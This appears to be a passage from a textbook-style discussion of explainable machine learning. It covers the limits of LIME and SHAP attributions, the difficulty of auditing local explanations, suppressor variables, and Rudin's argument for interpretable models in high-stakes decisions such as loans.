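### Behaviour that no probe reached

Suppose the model behaves oddly on 0.1% of the probe distribution. The chance that 1,000 random probes all miss this region is 0.999^1000, or 37%. With 5,000 probes, the chance falls to 0.7%. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes 2,995 probes, or about three million if the region is only one millionth of the distribution.

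Probes can land in the 0.1% region without anyone noticing. About five of LIME's default 5,000 probes would land there. With yes/no features and equal weights, five changed outputs would move a coefficient by about 0.002 at most. That is less than the sampling error of 0.007 in the loan example, so someone would have to look at the individual outputs to see that anything was wrong.

Behaviour this rare among the probes can still matter, because the region where it occurs can be common among real applicants. In the earlier example with ten pairs of matching columns, all the real applicants together made up less than 0.1% of LIME's probes.

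A narrow question can be answered without random probes. If an instance has 20 yes/no features, there are 20 ways to change one feature and 190 ways to change two, so 210 queries establish with certainty whether any of these changes would reverse the decision. This doesn't work for numerical features, which have too many possible values to try them all.

Knowing something about the model's structure also reduces the number of queries. Suppose the bank guarantees that none of the three facts in the loan model can ever lower the risk. Four queries then determine the whole model:

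- The model flags A and B together, so it must also flag all three.
- It flags A and C together.
- It doesn't flag A alone, so it can't flag an applicant with none of the three.
- It doesn't flag B and C together, so it can't flag B alone or C alone.

The guarantee has to come from how the bank built the model. Testing with random queries has the same problem, since the queries might miss the exceptions.

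### What attributions leave undetermined

Even exact attributions can fail to answer a reader's question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats such a question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output, or that it would not. The reader uses the attributions to choose one of the hypotheses.

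They measure success by two rates: how often the reader is right when the first hypothesis is true, and how often when the second is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the first hypothesis 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the first kind of case and 30% of the second. For any such guesser, the two rates add up to 1. The theorem states that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total, given these assumptions:

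- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average, as Shapley values do. (This isn't the completeness of a ranking.)
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- **Many-valued features:** the features are continuous or take many values, so the model has room to vary near the instance.
- **A rich class of models:** the model could be any member of a class flexible enough to behave in either way near the instance and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

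Two models with a single feature, t, show why. Suppose t is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model outputs t, and so does the second, except between 0.6 and 0.8, where it outputs 1.4 − t. For an applicant with t = 0.7, both models output 0.7. Both also have an average output of 0.5, because they differ only between 0.6 and 0.8, where each averages 0.7. Completeness therefore forces both to give t the same attribution, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But a small increase in t raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and nobody can tell which will happen from the attribution alone.

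Two direct queries, at t = 0.65 and t = 0.75, settle the question. The first model outputs 0.65 and 0.75, and the second outputs 0.75 and 0.65. The queries succeed because they use inputs for which the two hypotheses make different predictions, whereas the attribution compares the instance with an average over all inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that direct queries can answer questions of this kind, although someone has to state the question first.

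The theorem covers the interventional version of SHAP, which Kernel SHAP approximates, and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients. It does not cover LIME, because its coefficients don't have to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The theorem also doesn't apply to MES, Anchors or counterfactual search, which don't divide a prediction among the features.

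LIME isn't necessarily better for answering the question, though. If it divides t into four equal ranges, draws values evenly within each, and weights all probes equally, its coefficient is 0.17 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, so the model whose output would fall gets the larger positive coefficient.

The result is about the worst case, which prior knowledge can rule out. If we know that the model is linear, we can divide the attribution of 0.2 by the applicant's distance of 0.2 from the average value of t and recover the correct slope of 1. But we can't learn from the attributions alone that the model is linear.

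### Checking an explanation from outside

A rejected loan applicant may suspect that the bank's explanation is misleading, since the bank controls both the model and the explanation method. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many cases an outside auditor would need in order to check such explanations. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and an explanation for each, but can't choose which inputs to submit.

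In the auditing framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. For an anchor, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the classifier gives the same prediction everywhere in it. The auditor sets an acceptable error rate and estimates the share of explanations that exceed it. Shapley values don't fit the framework because they don't come with a region or a classifier.

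An auditor can test an explanation only on other people in the sample who fall into its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. The rule "A and B" covers a quarter of the loan applicants, so a sample of 100 contains about 25 people on whom to test it. A rule that fixes 20 independent yes/no facts, each true of half the population, covers about one person in a million, so an auditor would need to see about a million decisions to expect a single test of it.

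An auditor cannot always check explanations by combining weak evidence from many small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a few points in a region give the auditor no information about whether the explanations are accurate.

Choosing larger regions doesn't always solve the problem. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one case in a billion.

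These results don't apply to an auditor who can choose the queries, because they can generate enough inputs to test a rule even if it covers few real applicants. However, someone can build a model that answers generated inputs differently from real ones, so an explanation that passes these tests may still be wrong for real applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

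*XAudit* (2022) offers more support for using explanations to audit the model itself. In its experiments, every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases remained bad. But the paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, so its results don't help an auditor who doubts the bank's honesty.

### What moves the model and what causes the outcome

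Opening a checking account would remove our applicant's flag, but it might not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Queries show what the model responds to. To find out what affects repayment, the bank would need data on who repaid, and probably an experiment.

A model can even depend on a feature that has no statistical relation to the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, adapted here to a bank. Let z be 1 for an applicant who will default and −1 for one who will repay. The bank can't observe z, but it has a financial stress score, x₁ = z + η, where η is a distortion from seasonal spending. It also measures the seasonal spending separately, as x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ contains no information about default. But the model x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it predicts default perfectly.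 Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable* because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose an applicant has z = 1 and η = 3, so x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and the model's output is 1. If both features average zero in the population, the explanations are:

| Explanation | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's weights, up to a common factor | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 4 | −3 |
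| Smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

All three describe the model correctly, since it does subtract x₂. But a reader might conclude from the chart that heavy seasonal spending is a sign of a safe borrower, and from the counterfactual that spending more would help. Looking only at the top feature doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature that carries the information.

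*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations, where LIME, SHAP and Anchors all failed to dismiss the suppressors as unimportant. The paper says it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

Some measures do give the suppressor zero, because they account for how the features vary together in the data. One is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. Turner's score S is proportional to such a covariance, so MES would also give every statement about x₂ a score of zero if its probes kept the real relation between x₁ and x₂. If MES drew the two features independently, x₂ would get a nonzero score.

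Whether x₂ should get zero importance depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. This definition suits a researcher looking for risk factors, but it would mislead an engineer who removed x₂ as unimportant, because the model's predictions would then change with the season even when the risk did not.

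A related experiment tests whether attributions reflect what a model learned from its training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In another, half of the pictures of each animal had one, and in a third, none did. The watermark helped distinguish cats from dogs only in the first set. When networks trained on that set were tested on pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes, their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

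Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. All five highlighted the watermark whichever dataset the network was trained on. Whether a picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermark's area received, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The attributions looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter.

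The methods all use the network's internals, so the result may not hold for LIME or RISE. The attributions may also be less mistaken than they appear. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. An attribution to the watermark could correctly reflect that effect. But it wouldn't show whether the network had learned to associate watermarks with dogs, which is what someone looking for a faulty training set wants to know.

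### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, people should stop explaining black-box models and use models that anyone can read. She rejects the assumption that this costs accuracy. On structured data with meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One of her examples predicts arrest within two years for three groups of defendants:

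- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

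Her main objection to explanations is that they "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. This is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but less so for explanations of one prediction. The rule "A and B" is exactly right about everyone it covers, but it can't replace the loan model because it doesn't cover the other applicants. It is hard to know whether a local rule is right when the model is too large to check completely.

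Rudin proposes that no one should deploy a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which an organisation would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That would be nearly impossible, since an organisation can't test every interpretable model. Rudin's weaker alternative seems more practical. It only requires organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would also show whether the black box is more accurate.

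Turner's German credit example supports her view, since the best model was a logistic regression that the bank could have interpreted without MES. Her evidence doesn't cover language models, and it is weaker for images, where she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

Many people who need explanations can't replace the model. A fraud analyst has to work with whatever the bank has installed, and a rejected applicant has even less say. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from secrecy and that many organisations lack the skill to build interpretable models. She also accepts that explanations can expose some faults, and writes that even an explained black box would have revealed that a network was reading the word "portable" on X-ray images. The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that this is too hopeful, because people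 often failed to reject a faulty model unless someone had warned them what to look for.

Mittelstadt and colleagues partly defend local explanations by comparing them to Newtonian physics, which is false in general but reliable for most engineering because engineers know where it fails. A surrogate can similarly help someone who knows which inputs it covers and how well it fits them. They add that researchers mostly neglect to test or document these limits, and that a layperson who isn't told them may be misled. A bank that can't replace its model could at least supply the region the surrogate covers, its measured fidelity and the probe distribution with every explanation.
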